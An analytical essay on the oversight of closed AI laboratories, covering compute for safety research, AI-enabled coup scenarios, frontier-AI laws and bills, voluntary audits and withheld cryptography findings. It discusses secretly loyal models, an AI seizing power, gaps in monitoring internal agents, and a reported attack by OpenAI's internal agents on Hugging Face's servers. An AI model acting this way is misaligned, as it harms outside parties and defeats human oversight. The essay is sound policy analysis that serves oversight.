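OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Even if it had kept the promise, that amount would have quickly become a smaller share of its total as it added more computing power. If a company triples its computing power every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the total after one year and just over 2% after two. A laboratory that wants safety research to keep pace has to promise a share of the computing power it will have later, when its models are more dangerous.

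The team's failure supports the argument for a laboratory without products, at least if Leike was right about the cause. OpenAI was selling ChatGPT to a fast-growing number of customers, and serving them took chips and attention. But this is one team at one company, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who had left or spoke anonymously. Some of the refusals may have had more to do with capability research than with customers.

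OpenAI has since returned to the Superalignment team's central idea on a larger scale. It says it has built an automated research intern and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the team's original deadline. OpenAI expects the automated researcher to work on both capability and alignment, so the company will again have to decide how much computing power to devote to each.

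SSI, which Sutskever founded a month after leaving OpenAI, will also have to decide how to divide its chips between safety and capability research. It has no customers to serve, but a researcher who wants chips for a safety experiment still has to compete with colleagues who want them for a bigger model. Because SSI treats safety and capability as one task, it may not have a separate safety budget to protect.

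## Can outsiders check what a closed laboratory does?

Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can see how it divides its chips, or whether its safety work is ahead of its capability work. Even honest and careful staff make mistakes, and outsiders sometimes notice them first. Hugging Face detected the July attack on its servers before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's research, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm.

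Outsiders also need time to prepare for what a new system can do. A bank, for example, can't replace its encryption in a week. And if a company's leaders decided to misuse their system, only someone they did not control could stop them.

### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Today even dictators need soldiers to obey them and officials to run the government, and any of these people can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies.

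Three things would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to work normally for everyone else, and if that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A few people could also have sole access to a system that was better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. A closed laboratory that built a superintelligence as planned would automatically create the third condition.

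A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 1,000 people then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret (0.99^1000), while one that needs five people and a superintelligence has a 95% chance.

One objection is that a laboratory has no army. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) lists three routes to power: subverting existing armed forces, building private ones that AI controls, and using elected office to dismantle checks and balances. A company that had sold nothing would find the first route difficult, because the army would not be running the company's models. Private forces would require factories, which are hard to hide. Secrecy gives a laboratory sole access to its system but fewer ways to use it, unless it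 has an ally in government.

Another objection is that the system might refuse to help the plotters, or might seize power for itself. A company could train its models to refuse, but the people who control the training could also remove the refusal. If the plotters gave a misaligned system real power, they might lose control to it, but that would not make anyone else safer.

The argument is speculative, since nobody has tried this. Several independent institutions could have access to the company's system, and auditors could look for hidden loyalties, but only if the company lets outsiders in. The argument doesn't show that the company should release the system to everyone, including criminals.

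### What the law requires before release

According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any developer that has started to train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so some of its duties begin at training. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, gives the deadline as 15 days. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

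Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. They must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A large developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

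These summaries give the state some warning about unreleased models, but the company writes them and nobody outside has to check them. They are also exempt from California's public records law, so other researchers can't look for errors.

New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Its main duties also apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

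The European Union's AI Act focuses on release. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10^25 operations, which can happen before training ends. But the Act's duties apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and its preamble generally exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to assess risks during development and to give the EU's AI Office a safety report before release. The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

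### The federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would go much further. It is still a bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with a company's size:

- Every frontier developer would report critical safety incidents to a new official at the Commerce Department, and publish a report on each model when it released it.
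- A large developer would also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, and report catastrophic risks from its models, including those in internal use.
- A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the government.

The yearly audit covers only whether a company follows its own framework, which could be weak. The verification organisation would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day.

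The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and could be renewed only on a new finding. A company that disobeyed could have to pay $10 million a day. This is the only measure here that would clearly let a government stop work on an unreleased model. But the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger, probably from the company or its evaluators.

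The threshold of 10^26 operations in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a weakness, because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power to train. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so more dangerous models could fall outside the law as training becomes more efficient. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects.

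Anthropic had been circulating a draft of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The companies they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

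Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that these evaluators would need no licence. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the order's harm to the company. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

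Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted, and promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was dissatisfied because Anthropic had still offered the draft as a starting point. Needing a court order would be a particular problem with a closed laboratory, because most of the evidence would be inside it.

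A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, covers dangerous abilities as well as accidents, so a company would have something to report before anything went wrong. One such ability is speeding up AI development so much that it could seriously affect national security or public safety.

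### Checks that companies accept voluntarily

Outsiders have learned more about unreleased models from voluntary checks, such as Anthropic's risk reports and METR's work inside both companies, than from any of these laws. In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The outside audits that the White House accord promises would be voluntary too.

The companies decide whom to admit and what the visitors may publish. They have reason to be careful, since every visitor adds to the risk of theft. They may also remove evidence to avoid helping rivals, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. But a company could give the same reason for removing an embarrassing result, and readers would find it hard to tell the difference.

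Rival laboratories have the skill and motive to find faults in each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, but Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they used only publicly available ones. An exchange like that would not help outsiders check a closed laboratory, which has no public models to test.

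Companies also publish accounts of their own failures. In August, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The admission was candid, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. Outsiders cannot tell how many failures that harmed no one outside the company go unreported.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

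In the first week of December, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how much to reveal about the cryptographic weaknesses each had separately found using unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods.

There is a good case for what the two companies did. A published method could have helped criminals before anyone had time to switch to safer algorithms. Defenders did not need the method, because the remedy is to move to the newer "post-quantum" standards whatever the details of the attack. Those standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they had released the models without testing whether they could find such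 weaknesses, a customer might have found them first.

The public warnings went less well. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of security companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

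Experts had no such trouble with a result that Anthropic had published two days earlier, a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption found by its unreleased models. Independent cryptographers examined the attack and concluded that it was not practical. In July, Anthropic had also published its models' attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. It seems to publish findings that threaten no system in use and withhold those that do. That policy is sensible, but it leaves outsiders least able to check the most important findings.

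The companies could allow a partial check without revealing their methods. If an attack is practical, a cryptographer could create a test key and ask the company to break it. A correct answer would prove that the attack works, but it would also reveal which algorithm is weak. For a subtler weakness, the company could show the proof to a few independent experts who agreed to keep it secret.

Secrecy may not last long either. If two companies found the weaknesses separately, others probably can. Suppose five more groups each have a 10% chance of doing so before the switch is complete. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The companies have not published exactly when they found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the available time has passed.

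Until systems have switched, two companies and some officials know how to attack something that nearly everyone uses. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it has reasons beyond defence to value such knowledge. This is a small example of the sole access that worries Davidson and colleagues. As far as anyone knows, the companies have behaved responsibly, but the public had to rely on their good conduct. Most rules on incidents cover harm, theft and loss of control, not discoveries made in tests.

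The companies also had a replacement ready, because cryptographers had spent years preparing the post-quantum standards in public. A laboratory with a superintelligence might discover dangers for which nobody outside had prepared a remedy, and a warning without details would then be of little use.

### A company with no customers

Suppose a company in California has 60 staff, no products and no customers. It has raised $4 billion and spent $1.5 billion of it on AI development. It is now using more than 10^26 operations to train a model that it hopes will become a superintelligence. The table shows which checks would apply to the company before it releases the model.

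| Check | Laws in force in December 2026 | If the FRONTIER Act also passed |
|---|---|---|
| Law | It must report critical safety incidents to California | It must report them to the Commerce Department, which could order it to stop training |
| Audit | None | Probably none |
| Disclosure | No public report before release | Probably none before release |
| Whistleblowers | California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks | The bill adds nothing |

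Most of the gaps come from revenue thresholds. California requires internal-use summaries only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and has more than $50 million in gross revenues. The company easily meets the spending condition but has sold nothing. It might still qualify through interest, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues" and the company's remaining $2.5 billion would earn $100 million a year at 4%. Its lawyers would presumably argue that interest doesn't count.

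The company could invite auditors, and its investors might insist on seeing its work. But investors want the company to succeed, and they have no duty to tell anyone else what they find. The European rules would have little effect on the company until it entered the European market.

Whistleblowers are the most promising check because they already know what is happening. If each of 60 staff had an independent 1% chance of reporting a serious danger, the chance of at least one report would be 45%. If better protection raised each person's chance to 3%, that chance would rise to 84%. A leader could lower both figures by telling fewer people what is happening.

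California's protection may also work poorly for such a company. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, but this company is too small to have that duty, and in a team of 60 a report could easily identify its author. If the company treats safety and capability as one task, it is also unclear whether assessing risks is everyone's job or almost nobody's. Samp, Tobey and colleagues note in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that a June draft of the federal legislation included whistleblower protections. The July bill has no section on them.

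Congress could close the largest gap by changing a few words so that a developer counts as large if it meets either the revenue or the spending condition. This company would then face yearly audits and have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. The audits would start no sooner than a year after the law passed, and a company working at the pace of 2026 might have trained several more models by then. If the company found a method efficient enough to stay below 10^26 operations, neither California's law nor the federal bill would apply to it.
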